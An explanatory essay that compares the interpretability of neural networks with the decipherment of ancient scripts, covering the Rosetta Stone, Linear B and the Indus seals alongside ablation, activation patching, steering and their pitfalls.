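# Causal intervention as a substitute for bilingual texts in reading neural networks

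## The argument that experiments can replace a bilingual text

Neural networks are the programs behind current AI systems, and interpretability is the research that tries to work out what happens inside them. This work resembles deciphering a lost script, because there is a great deal of structure to study and no dictionary. But a scholar of inscriptions has a fixed set of objects whose makers died long ago, while a researcher with a network on her computer can run it as often as she likes, on any input, and change any number inside it as it runs. Some people think this freedom makes up for the lack of a bilingual text, meaning one message written in both an unread script and a known one. Others think the main difficulty remains.

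The Indus script, carved on small stone seals some 4,000 years ago, shows the problem epigraphers face. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), the inscriptions are typically about five signs long, no bilingual text has been found, and scholars do not know what language the Indus people spoke. On November 24, 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions with the help of the AI assistant Claude. Claude had guessed what the signs depicted, put the guesses into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and looked for the language whose proper names best fitted the seals, which was Tamil. Then Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese and got a Japanese reading of one of the same seals. Raj had a control, in which he scrambled the signs and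 tried again, but neither man could test a reading by carving a new seal and seeing how an Indus official responded to it.

### Networks, activations, features and labels

A neural network is a long calculation. The numbers that go in may encode a picture or a piece of text. They pass through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network's weights determine how much each number counts in the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

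A network's activation at a layer is the set of numbers it computes there for a given input. An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Activations take the place of the unread inscriptions. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer correctly without writing down any intermediate step, so if anything in the model corresponds to "spider", it must be somewhere in the activations.

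A feature is a part of activation space, often a single direction, that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. They look for directions because single neurons tend to take part in several unrelated things. Definitions differ on whether a feature must be meaningful to humans. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature purely geometrically and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, define features as human-interpretable properties of the input that the model represents internally, which makes human concepts part of the definition before anyone has run an experiment.

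A label is the word or description that an interpreter attaches to a feature, such as "coffee" or "refusal". The interpreter is often another language model, which looks at passages where the feature is active and proposes a description. These labels can be badly wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automated labels did not fit how the features behaved, and Joshi and colleagues note that the usual scores for automated descriptions can be high even for random structure. So hardly anyone trusts a label on its own. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, the evidence is when the feature is active, whether the pattern carries over to new data, and what changes when somebody alters the feature.

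### What a researcher can do to a network

An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the calculation run on. Three kinds come up constantly, along with a fourth procedure that leaves the internal states alone:

- Ablation removes a state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. In one network that generates images, ablating certain neurons made the trees disappear from the pictures.
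- Activation patching replaces a state with the value it had on another input. Millière and Buckner's example starts with a run on "The capital of France is", from which the researcher saves the activations. She then runs "The capital of Germany is" with one component swapped for its saved French value, and if the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries something the answer depends on.
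- Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation to push behaviour one way. As *Physics Steering* (2025) explains, the vector is one that researchers have computed beforehand to represent a concept.
- Querying means choosing an input, running the network and recording the output, together with any activations of interest. With a language model the input can be a question in plain English.

Judging how much each of these interventions establishes is technical and easy to get wrong, but they all let researchers change part of a network and observe the effect. No comparable experiment is possible with the Indus seals.

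### The case for experiments

The argument that this power can stand in for a bilingual text has four steps.

1. Decipherers need bilingual texts because they cannot produce new evidence.
2. A researcher can alter a network at any point and observe every consequence.
3. The causes and effects of a state fix what it means, or at least allow a researcher to find out what it means.
4. So intervention can do the bilingual text's work.

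The historical record gives step 1 some support. Adkins (2026) writes in *Cracking the code* that every deciphered ancient language needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative of the language. An anchor is any fact from outside an unread system that ties one of its signs or states to something already understood. It need not be a bilingual text, since Michael Ventris read Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, without one. The weak point in step 1 is the reason it gives for needing bilingual texts. Decipherers may need them because their evidence is fixed, or because signs have to connect with something the reader already understands. If the second reason is right, another ten thousand seals in the same unread script would not make the connection, and a large supply of new evidence could still be the wrong kind.

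Step 2 is the most secure premise. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared his job with a neuroscientist's and found his own much easier. He can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he wants, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. He can see every connection and its strength, and he can switch a neuron off or force it on without surgery. Researchers at other institutions can study the identical network, so everyone who works on the image network InceptionV1 can look up the same car detector. The Stanford AI Lab goes further in a post on causal explanation, saying that networks give researchers ground-truth knowledge of the causal relationships between all their components.

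"Every consequence" holds for any one experiment, but according to the same post, the number of groupings of states that one might test is astronomically large, so someone has to choose which to test. Ground truth about causes also differs from external ground truth about meaning, which would be independent knowledge of what a state stands for, against which to check a reading. Step 3 is needed to get from ground truth about causes to ground truth about meaning.

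An example supports step 3. Suppose that a certain state in a language model takes one value whenever a riddle is about spiders and another when it is about ants. Swapping the ant value into the spider riddle changes the answer from eight legs to six, and similar swaps change what the model goes on to write about webs and about insects. At some point it becomes hard to say what more the state would need in order to stand for "spider". One recent technique comes close to turning this reasoning into a procedure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimate how a small change to an activation alters the model's readiness to produce each token, now or later, and average this over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary, labeled with that token. The labels come from these estimated effects,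 so no annotator has to supply them.

Still, the premise has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a state's content is nothing more than its causes and effects, and the weak version is only that these are good enough evidence of its content. The argument needs only the weak version, but even that has a gap. Mainstream philosophical theories, as Millière and Buckner summarise them, set three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. Experiments clearly provide evidence about the first two. Misrepresentation is harder, because a state that can be wrong has to be wrong about something, and it is not obvious that measurements within the network can determine what that is. And if the causes that matter lie outside the network, with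 actual spiders and the people who wrote about them, then step 2 provides only some of the causes that step 3 requires.

### The case against

The opposing argument grants nearly all of step 2 and starts from what an experiment returns.

1. An intervention returns an effect, which is a change in some other numbers and finally in the output.
2. To count as evidence about what a state stands for, the effect needs a description, such as "the model refused" or "the trees disappeared".
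3. The description uses concepts that people had before the experiment.
4. So the experiment has not replaced the outside anchor. The anchor comes in with the description of the effect.

Joshi and colleagues make much of this argument. They point out that interpretability lacks true concept labels, and that experiments on networks need people to annotate the outputs with concepts they can understand. Methods that claim to work without human supervision have, in their phrase, relocated it, partly into the interpretation that comes afterwards. They compare the field to a first contact with an unknown speaker, where "cold" might refer to temperature or discomfort, or be a metaphor. A footnote calls the situation "analogous to cryptography without a Rosetta Stone". They still argue that interpretability needs more causal reasoning and better experiments. In one of their examples, nobody can tell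 a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking or weighing, but a magnet separates them at once. They accept that new kinds of interaction reveal new structure, but deny that this also tells us which concept the structure represents.

In *The Hittite problem*, the computational linguist Aryaman Arora imagines a spy who has compromised every channel of communication in a foreign government but cannot decrypt a single internal message. The spy can erase messages, swap them for old ones, and watch what the government does. If he replaces today's message on one channel with a random one from the past and the government suddenly cannot feed its people, he has found somebody responsible for agriculture. This is a real discovery made without a codebook, but it relied on the spy already knowing what a famine was. He could see the government's decisions in a world he shared with it,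 and that shared world was the anchor that let him connect the channel to the word "agriculture". Arora's own conclusion favors intervention. He argues that a spy should care about how the government uses information, which only tampering shows.

Human concepts also enter before the experiment, in the choice of what to test. Olah acknowledges this in the essay that praises unlimited access. A neuron that responds to dog heads may be detecting an ear, fur, or something that merely tends to accompany dogs. Nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so researchers cannot simply list a few hypotheses and run an experiment to distinguish them. Olah's remedy is to start from random noise and adjust an image until the neuron responds strongly, so that whatever appears in the image is there because it drove the neuron. This removes much of the guesswork about causes, but a person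 still has to look at the image and identify it as a dog head.

The third premise may be too strong as stated. Joshi and colleagues expect that some structure in networks will match no existing human concept and will need new words, and people do learn new concepts from experiments (nobody had the concept of an electron before there was physics). A defender of experiments can say that researchers would coin a word for whatever plays the role they have found, and fill in its meaning as results came in. The critic will ask what the new word's definition would consist of. This question is easy to overlook with language models because their outputs are already words, and Gurnee and colleagues' labels are tokens from a vocabulary that people read and write. *Physics Steering* points out that there is less reason to expect human concepts inside a network trained on physics data. An experimenter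 working on such a network would get back numbers rather than words.

### Three questions in one

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the bilingual text's work", which covers at least three tasks: finding out which states matter, how they are organised, and what they stand for. A toy example from the Stanford AI Lab's post helps to distinguish them. A small network correctly adds three numbers, using three neurons between input and output. A researcher guesses that one of the neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers. The network gives 9 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 15 for 4, 5, 6. The researcher runs it on 1, 3, 5 again, but replaces that neuron's value with the one it had on 4, 5, 6. If the guess is right, the sum it holds changes from 4 to 9, and the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

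If changes to one of the other neurons never alter the output, that neuron does not matter for this task. An output of 14 is evidence about how the network is organised, since it fits a network that adds the first two numbers and then brings in the third. The neuron seems to stand for the sum of the first two numbers, but if the network were used in a shop's till, where the inputs are prices, it could stand for either a number or an amount of money. A defender of experiments may reply that the answer still lies in causes and effects, including those in the shop. A critic may reply that nobody would have found the connection to money by patching unless somebody had thought of it first.

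Epigraphers face these problems too. Some researchers doubt that the Indus signs record language, and suggest that they work more like coats of arms or makers' marks. Raj's paper proposes that each seal has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. This is mainly a claim about how the signs are organised, so it could be right even if every word he reads on the seals is wrong.

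## What a bilingual text supplies, and how some scripts were read without one

A bilingual text does several different things for a decipherer, and a substitute might manage some of them and not others. It helps her to:

- divide the text into units, which means working out which marks are separate signs and where words begin and end
- give the signs sound values
- give the words meanings
- check a proposed reading against evidence that she did not use in making it.

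Scholars can sometimes do one of these four jobs without the others. They can pronounce some ancient texts that they cannot understand, and they understood parts of others before they could pronounce them.

### The Rosetta Stone and Coptic

In July 1799, French soldiers rebuilding a fort near the Egyptian town of Rosetta found a broken slab with writing in three scripts: hieroglyphs at the top, demotic (a cursive Egyptian script) in the middle, and Greek at the bottom. The Greek was a decree of King Ptolemy V, and it ended with an order to set up copies "in sacred, and native, and Greek characters". So scholars had good reason to think that all three texts had the same content before they could read the Egyptian.

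They started with names, because a name sounds much the same in any language. Egyptian scribes drew oval rings, or cartouches, around certain groups of hieroglyphs, and in 1762 Jean-Jacques Barthélemy had suggested that the rings held the names of kings or gods. Scholars could therefore pick out likely names without a bilingual text, but the stone supplied a particular king to look for. Thomas Young, a British polymath, matched the signs in one cartouche to the sounds of "Ptolemaios" and tried the same with Queen Berenice's name. He arrived at thirteen sound values, of which six were right, three were partly right and four were wrong.

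A single name is easy to misread, because its sounds can be divided among seven or eight signs in many ways. Jean-François Champollion got a second name from an obelisk at Philae, which had one inscription in Greek and one in Egyptian. Both mentioned Ptolemy and Cleopatra, though neither was a translation of the other. Champollion had divided up "Ptolemy" differently from Young, and his signs for P, O and L appeared in the other cartouche where those sounds occur in "Cleopatra", but his sign for T did not. He decided that Egyptian scribes had more than one sign for that sound. A decipherer can defend almost any reading with an assumption like this, but Champollion later found a separate way to test it. He compared hieroglyphic texts that seemed to have the same content, noted where one sign replaced another, and got a list of interchangeable signs that matched his list from the cartouches.

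Ptolemy and Cleopatra are Greek names, though, and Young thought that the Egyptians had spelled by sound only when they wrote foreign words. Champollion needed Coptic to read native names. Coptic was the last stage of the Egyptian language, which Egyptian Christians wrote in an alphabet derived from Greek and kept using in church. In the best-known account, he was looking at a cartouche from Abu Simbel that began with a disc and ended with two signs he already read as S. If the disc represented the sun, he could read it as *re*, the Coptic word for "sun", which gave "Re-?-s-s". The Egyptian priest Manetho's king list included a Ramesses, so the middle sign was presumably M. The same M and S appear together on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek refers to birth, and the Coptic word for "birth" is *mise*.

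By this stage Champollion was relying on a picture, a related language, an ancient history book and the bilingual text. The stone's hieroglyphic portion was short and damaged, and by 1824 he could learn nothing more from it. He got most of the meanings from Coptic, which was an unreliable source. The Egyptologist Francis Llewellyn Griffith later compared its distance from ancient Egyptian to that of French from Latin. Some errors were also hard to notice. Champollion read the name "Ramesses" correctly even though he gave its middle sign the wrong value, since the sign stands for M and S together.

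The best check on Champollion's system came in 1866, long after his death, when Karl Richard Lepsius discovered the Canopus Decree, a second, largely intact parallel text. Nobody had used the decree to build the system, and its Egyptian text, read with the system, agreed with the Greek.

### Linear B before anyone could pronounce it

Linear B had no bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone. Arthur Evans dug up thousands of clay tablets at Knossos, on Crete, from 1900 onwards, and for fifty years nobody knew how to pronounce the signs or what language they recorded. Chadwick (1970) explains in *The Decipherment of Linear B* that scholars usually thought such a case hopeless without a bilingual text.

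Much of the first job was easy, because the scribes had put small vertical strokes between words. Emmett Bennett, an American scholar, did the harder part by working out which marks were separate signs and which were the same sign in different handwriting. There were just under ninety signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable.

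Scholars worked out some meanings next, well before any sounds. The tablets also had pictures of men, women, horses and wheels, followed by numerals. If a list had different words, each followed by the picture of a man and the number 1, the words were probably men's names. Chadwick thinks one could even imagine understanding texts in an unknown language without knowing how to pronounce a single sign. But this method depends on outside knowledge from the start, since the reader has to recognise a horse. For the word for "total", the only outside knowledge needed was arithmetic. The word came before a number at the bottom of a tablet, and that number was the sum of the ones above it, so anyone could confirm the guess by adding them up.

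Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, found a way to learn how the signs' sounds were related without knowing any of the sounds. She noticed sets of words that began alike but ended differently, and argued that the words in each set were grammatical forms of one word. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* illustrates this with the Italian for "good", *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. In a syllabic script these would be bu-o-no and bu-o-na. A reader who knew no Italian could infer that the two final signs probably share a consonant and differ in their vowel.

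Michael Ventris, an architect who worked on the script in his spare time, extended this to the whole sign list. He collected 159 words from the tablets found at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, that seemed to change their endings. He also used spelling variations, including a place where a scribe had corrected one sign to another, on the theory that people confuse signs that sound alike. Signs that marked the same gender in different words probably shared a vowel, as the endings of *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* do in Latin. By September 1951 he had a grid of five columns and fifteen rows. Signs in a column were supposed to share a vowel and signs in a row a consonant. Here is part of the version he made the following February, with the numbers that scholars now use for the signs:

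| | Column I | Column II | Column V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row VI | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Row VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Row VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Row IX | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| Row X | | 70 | |

The grid revealed a lot about the sounds of a language that nobody had identified, but it did not determine which consonant belonged to which row. Row VIII could have been labelled "n" and Row IX "m", or the other way round, without changing which signs went together. Ventris had tried to fill in the sounds by comparing the language with Etruscan, an ancient language of Italy that he thought was related to it. He got the vowels right but most of the consonants wrong.

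### Three town names

Ventris used outside facts to settle which sounds the signs stood for in a note dated June 1, 1952, which he called "a frivolous digression". He started from a group of words, including some of Kober's, that appeared in many different lists but did not seem to be people's names. Accounts of roughly the same period from the Syrian city of Ugarit had entries for towns, so he guessed that these words named towns too. Later Greek writers had preserved the names of several towns on Crete.

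He then gave values to three signs. Sign 08 was so common at the beginnings of words that it was probably a plain vowel, and he guessed *a*. He took the other two values from a script that Greeks on Cyprus had used centuries later and that scholars could already read. Sign 06 resembled the Cypriot *na*, and sign 37 the Cypriot *ti*. On the grid, 06 made Row VIII the *n* row and 37 made Column I the *i* column, so sign 30, where that row and column cross, had to be *ni*.

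Amnisos was the harbour town of Knossos, and its name in syllables would be something like a-mi-ni-so. Ventris looked for a word with sign 08 first and sign 30 third, and found only one suitable match, 08-73-30-12. If this was Amnisos, then 73 was *mi*, and the grid had already put 73 in the *i* column. Sign 12 became *so*, which made Column II the *o* column. Ventris could now use the grid to read most of another common name, 70-52-12, as ?o-no-so, which was surely Knossos. A third name, 69-53-12, looked like Tulissos, though he was less sure of it.

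Ventris had not yet assumed that the language was Greek, since a town can keep its name when its people change their language. Then one word for a commodity came out close to the Greek for "coriander", which proved little because the Greeks may have borrowed the word. After that, the endings of the adjectives formed from town names matched Greek endings, and so did one of the puzzling genitives. Ventris had expected to disprove the idea, but on July 1 he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek.

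Structure alone stopped being enough between February and June of 1952, and Ventris got further by using a very small anchor, which consisted of a likeness between a few signs and Cypriot ones, and the names of a few towns. This was enough because the grid made each guess imply several others that could have proved wrong. Earlier scholars had had similar anchors but could do little with them. Evans himself had noticed that two signs beside a picture of a small horse without a mane looked like the Cypriot *po* and *lo*, and *polos* is Greek for "foal". He was so sure that the language could not be Greek that he dismissed the match as coincidence, and with two signs and no grid it was hard to show that he was wrong. The Bulgarian linguist Vladimir Georgiev erred in the opposite direction. He believed that the tablets were largely in archaic Greek mixed with older words, which let him explain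 anything that did not fit. He translated one phrase as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Chadwick translated it as "in the month of Karaerios", with a different value for every sign.

A tablet from Pylos provided the check on Ventris's system. Carl Blegen's excavators found it in 1952, but it was legible only after cleaning the next year. In Ventris's system, one word read ti-ri-po-de, Greek for "two tripods", and was followed by a picture of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2. According to *Linear B Tablet, known as the "Tripod Tablet" (PY Ta 641)*, Ventris called the tablet a "kind of Rosetta Stone". The comparison fits because the picture and the word give the same information. The tablet was convincing mainly because Ventris had not used it to work out his system. The same match would have been much weaker evidence if he had. In 1958 the classicist A. J. Beattie alleged that Ventris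 had seen the tablet before settling on Greek, and Blegen replied that it had been under lock and key until late July 1952.

The decipherment of Linear B is still incomplete. In *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Judson notes that Ventris had values for about two-thirds of the signs at the time of his broadcast, and that nearly one-sixth still have no secure value. Many of these signs are too rare to provide enough evidence, and a few more tablets might be enough to read them.

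### Scripts that people can pronounce but not read

Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. The two share about sixty signs, so scholars can guess the sounds of much of Linear A from the Linear B values. They can also tell that many of the tablets are inventories. The word they read as *ku-ro* comes before sums, so it presumably means "total". But they still don't know what most of the words mean, even when they know roughly how they sounded, because they haven't matched them to any known language. Adkins calls the language an isolate, with neither a bilingual text nor a confirmed relative.

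The sounds of Etruscan are fairly certain because the Etruscans wrote in a modified Greek alphabet. Many inscriptions survive, most of them short and from tombs. Linguists have got a partial vocabulary from them, but as with Linear A, there is no close relative to supply the rest. Gold sheets found at Pyrgi in 1964 pair an Etruscan text with a roughly matching Phoenician one, but this bilingual text is too short to help with more than a few words.

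Ugaritic, the language of the city whose accounts had helped Ventris, was written in a script that was unknown when archaeologists found the first tablets in 1929, and there was no bilingual text. Hans Bauer and Édouard Dhorme had largely deciphered it by the end of 1930. Bauer guessed that the language was Semitic, like Hebrew, and looked for signs in the positions where Semitic languages put their prefixes and suffixes. He was right, so he could find most of the vocabulary in dictionaries of related languages. Ugaritic clearly shows that decipherers can succeed without a bilingual text, but it is consistent with Adkins's claim that they need an anchor, because Hebrew and its relatives served as one.

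Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a 1974 book on archaeological decipherment, offers a possible challenge to Adkins's claim. In a comment that became Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A*, she says that one can calculate how much text a provable decipherment requires for each kind of script. By her account, if the language of Linear A is unrelated to any known one, too little text has been found so far. This seems to imply that with enough text one could decipher a script without knowing a related language. She may be right, but more Linear A would also mean more pictures, more sums and more information about where people kept the tablets. It is hard to tell how much the extra text alone would help.

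### What AI has changed so far

Jiaming Luo and Regina Barzilay of MIT and Yuan Cao of Google built a system that repeated two of these decipherments, Ugaritic and Linear B, as described in the World Economic Forum's *A.I. is translating messages of long-lost languages* (2019). The system relied on the tendency of related languages to distribute their symbols and words in similar ways, so it needed a known relative for each language, Hebrew for Ugaritic and ancient Greek for Linear B. Ventris did not know that Linear B recorded Greek when he started.

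A later MIT algorithm also tried to identify the related language. According to Freethink's *Bringing lost languages back to life with AI*, it correctly picked out the closest relatives of Ugaritic and Gothic. For Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it found Basque closer than several other candidates but not close enough to count as related. Being able to reject every candidate is important because one language in any fixed list will fit best, even if it is unrelated to the language of the script. Around 1950, for example, the German scholar Ernst Sittig wrongly assumed that the language of Linear B was related to a non-Greek language of Cyprus. Of the fourteen signs he considered certain, he had read only three correctly.

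In 2026 amateurs used AI assistants to try to read undeciphered scripts. Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced in June that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose writer knows him socially, describes his method. He studied a prayer formula that recurs at several sanctuaries. Most of its signs had values borrowed from Linear B, but one word contained a sign that does not occur in Linear B. Di Mino read this sign as *na*, which gave him a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then proposed readings for 40 signs and translations for 408 words. He used Claude Code to write programs that searched and cross-referenced the inscriptions, and linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the results.

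The weak point in Di Mino's reading is that a single guess supplied the sound of the sign, the meaning of the word and the identity of the language. Ventris's guess about Amnisos, by contrast, had to agree with a grid he had made months earlier for other reasons. Di Mino does say that his work also resolves some problems in Linear B, which would be a similar check if specialists agreed. Before Di Mino's announcement, Barber had pointed out that a Semitic language would be an especially hard case. Semitic roots consist of consonants, and much of the grammar is in the vowels between them, while each Linear A sign generally combines a consonant with a vowel.

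Siva Raj told National Geographic that his reading of the Indus seals began when Claude answered that the task was impossible because there was no Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one, asked how, and tried to imitate the method. But he worked with Claude on the assumption that most signs stood for whole words, and a picture of a fish can suggest several words in almost any language. He had nothing like a grid to rule out most of the choices, which helps to explain why Garlapati could get a Japanese reading from the same code.

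AI has made it much easier to search a body of inscriptions and test hypotheses on it. That should help with sorting signs, finding repeated formulas and comparing languages. But people will also try many more readings, and more of them will fit by luck, so independent checks matter more than before. No AI-assisted work has produced a new anchor that specialists accept.

### What a substitute would have to do

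The decipherers of Linear B and Ugaritic had no bilingual text and could not produce new evidence, so the first step in the argument for experiments is wrong as it stands. Decipherers do need an anchor of some kind, but it can be smaller when they have worked out more of the pattern among the signs.

Decipherment needs some anchor almost by definition, since reading a text more or less consists in connecting it to things one understands. That the anchor can be small is a real finding, and it is encouraging for people who study neural networks. If three town names and some Cypriot signs were enough for Linear B, then researchers whose experiments reveal far more structure than Ventris ever had might need only a very small anchor.

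Of the four jobs, intervention does not have to supply sound values, because activations don't need to be pronounced and decipherers used sounds mostly to apply their knowledge of Greek, Coptic or Hebrew. It still has to divide a network into units and check proposed readings. Experiments look well suited to both, since a researcher can always run one that she did not use to form her hypothesis.

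The third job is to supply meanings. Suppose two researchers divide a network into the same units and agree on how the units affect one another, but disagree about what the units stand for. Intervention does this job if a further experiment would come out differently depending on who is right, and if the researchers can recognise the result without a label that one of them brought from outside. If they need a few outside facts first, intervention has done the work of Ventris's grid rather than that of the Rosetta Stone. It would then matter how many facts they need and how hard those are to get. They may be easy to get when the network is a language model that can produce text about itself.

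## What ablation, patching and steering each establish

Ablation, patching and steering support different conclusions, and the differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and two neurons between input and output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU is a standard operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

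| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone watching the network can see that h2 is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, but she has to change h2 to find out what difference it makes. The usual notation for this is the do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this notation, do(h2 := 0) means setting h2 to 0 whatever the inputs are and leaving every other rule unchanged. This differs from selecting the runs on which h2 was already 0. Those three runs leave out the input (1,1), and their average output is 2/3. Under do(h2 := 0), all four inputs count, and the average output is 1.

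### Ablation and dependence

The intervention do(h2 := 0) is a zero ablation. It changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the outputs for the other three inputs unchanged. So the output for (1,1) depends on h2, in the sense that it would have been different if h2 had been 0.

The replacement value matters, though. Setting h2 to its average over the four inputs, 0.25, changes every output, to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For the input (0,1), zero ablation suggests that the network doesn't use h2, while mean ablation suggests that it does. The two results are compatible because the experiments compare the actual value of h2 with different alternatives.

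*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this precise for language models that judge whether statements are true. The study pairs each true statement with a false one that is otherwise identical, and records a neuron's activation on both. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so that the midpoint, 4, favours neither answer. On the paper's scale, the neuron's actual value counts as +1, the midpoint as 0 and its value on the paired statement as −1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement then gives −4. This removes the signal for "true" and adds a signal for "false" four times as strong as the false statement's own. The dose also varies from pair to pair, and researchers don't choose it in an ordinary ablation study.

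Another difficulty is that networks usually spread information about a feature over many components. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain that disabling one part of such a network can disturb activity throughout it. A researcher may then see performance drop without knowing which disturbance was responsible.

### Components that hide the effect of an ablation

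If ablating a state doesn't change the network's output, the state may still have contributed to that output, because another part of the network can compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in language models, where one layer compensated after another was ablated.

The best-known case is GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) help to produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects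 of ablating each one alone.

One can't reliably find such backups by testing components one at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact network. They instead measure the effect of removing a component twice, with and without the main heads present, and look for components whose effect is larger when the main heads are gone. If one picks a known backup and some other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. However, it requires knowing which heads are the main ones.

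Researchers disagree about what the backups normally do. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues think the compensating components oppose the main ones all along, and that an ablation just removes what they were opposing. The two accounts imply different responses to a gradual intervention. The response of a component that switches on should stay flat for a while and then rise, whereas that of a component already opposing the main ones should change in proportion to the intervention. In four larger language models, 68 of the 81 components they tested followed a nearly straight line, as did seven of ten heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, and they tested the four larger models on only one true-or-false task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both processes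 in a different model. As the researchers removed ten heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

A single ablation couldn't have distinguished these accounts, but a graded series of interventions provides evidence about them. This is the kind of progress that defenders of experiments have in mind, because it didn't require anyone to know what the components stood for.

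### Patching and the transfer of information

In the same notation, patching a state h is do(h := h(x′)), where x′ is the input that supplies the new value. Patching h2 from (1,1) into (0,1) sets h2 to 1 while h1 stays at 1, so the output changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. The value of h2 on (1,1) therefore carries something that affects the network's output on (0,1).

*From Approximation to Emergence* scores a patch by dividing the change it causes in the output by the difference between the two unpatched outputs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and a score of 1 means it moved the output all the way to what the other input gives. Here the patch changes the output by −2, while the unpatched outputs differ by −1, so the score is 2 and the patch has overshot.

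Patching h1 instead moves the output in the wrong direction, to 2, for a score of −1. Patching both neurons gives 0, the output for (1,1), and a score of 1. A researcher who patched only one of the neurons would get a poor idea of how the network distinguishes these two inputs.

A score near 1 shows that the patched state was enough, in that setting, to produce the other input's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the state was necessary, or that no other state could have done the same. The backups in GPT-2 small are a good reason to take these limits seriously.

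### States that no input produces

An output of −1 is odd for a network that computes exclusive-or. Without the patch, the pair (h1, h2) is always (0,0), (1,0) or (2,1). The patch changed it to (1,1), a state that no input produces.

Suppose a rule at the end of the network reads any output above 0.5 as "yes" and anything else as "no". A researcher guesses that h2 signals that both inputs are on. She predicts that switching h2 on will change the answer for (0,1) from yes to no, and she is right. Her guess is reasonable, but she may not notice that she has confirmed it with a state that plays no part in how the network normally works.

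Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is a common problem. For example, the natural activations for some class of inputs might fill a disc of radius r. If a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point, the patched activation is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that patching of this kind will eventually leave the natural range for any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

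In tests, three methods that people use on real networks all moved activations away from their natural distribution. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe each activation with a few features. The third is a learned form of patching used to match networks to algorithms.

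Some of these departures are harmless. Adding (2,1) to the neurons of the exclusive-or network never changes the output, because 2 − 2·1 = 0, so an intervention that was wrong only in that direction would still give the right output. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a small network with a unit that is inactive on every natural input, then added the average difference between class A and class B to the activations for class B. The network then output A, but in one of the two cases its score came entirely from the normally inactive unit. When they extended the example, the same intervention produced A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, including contexts in which the network would not normally output C. Tests run only in the contexts that produced A would not have detected the C outputs.

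The proposed remedy is to add a penalty when training a learned patch. For each patched activation, the researcher averages natural activations that have the values the patched one is supposed to have, then penalises the patched activation's distance from that average. In a language model with about seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In simulated data, training with the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the results transferred better to held-out classes. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

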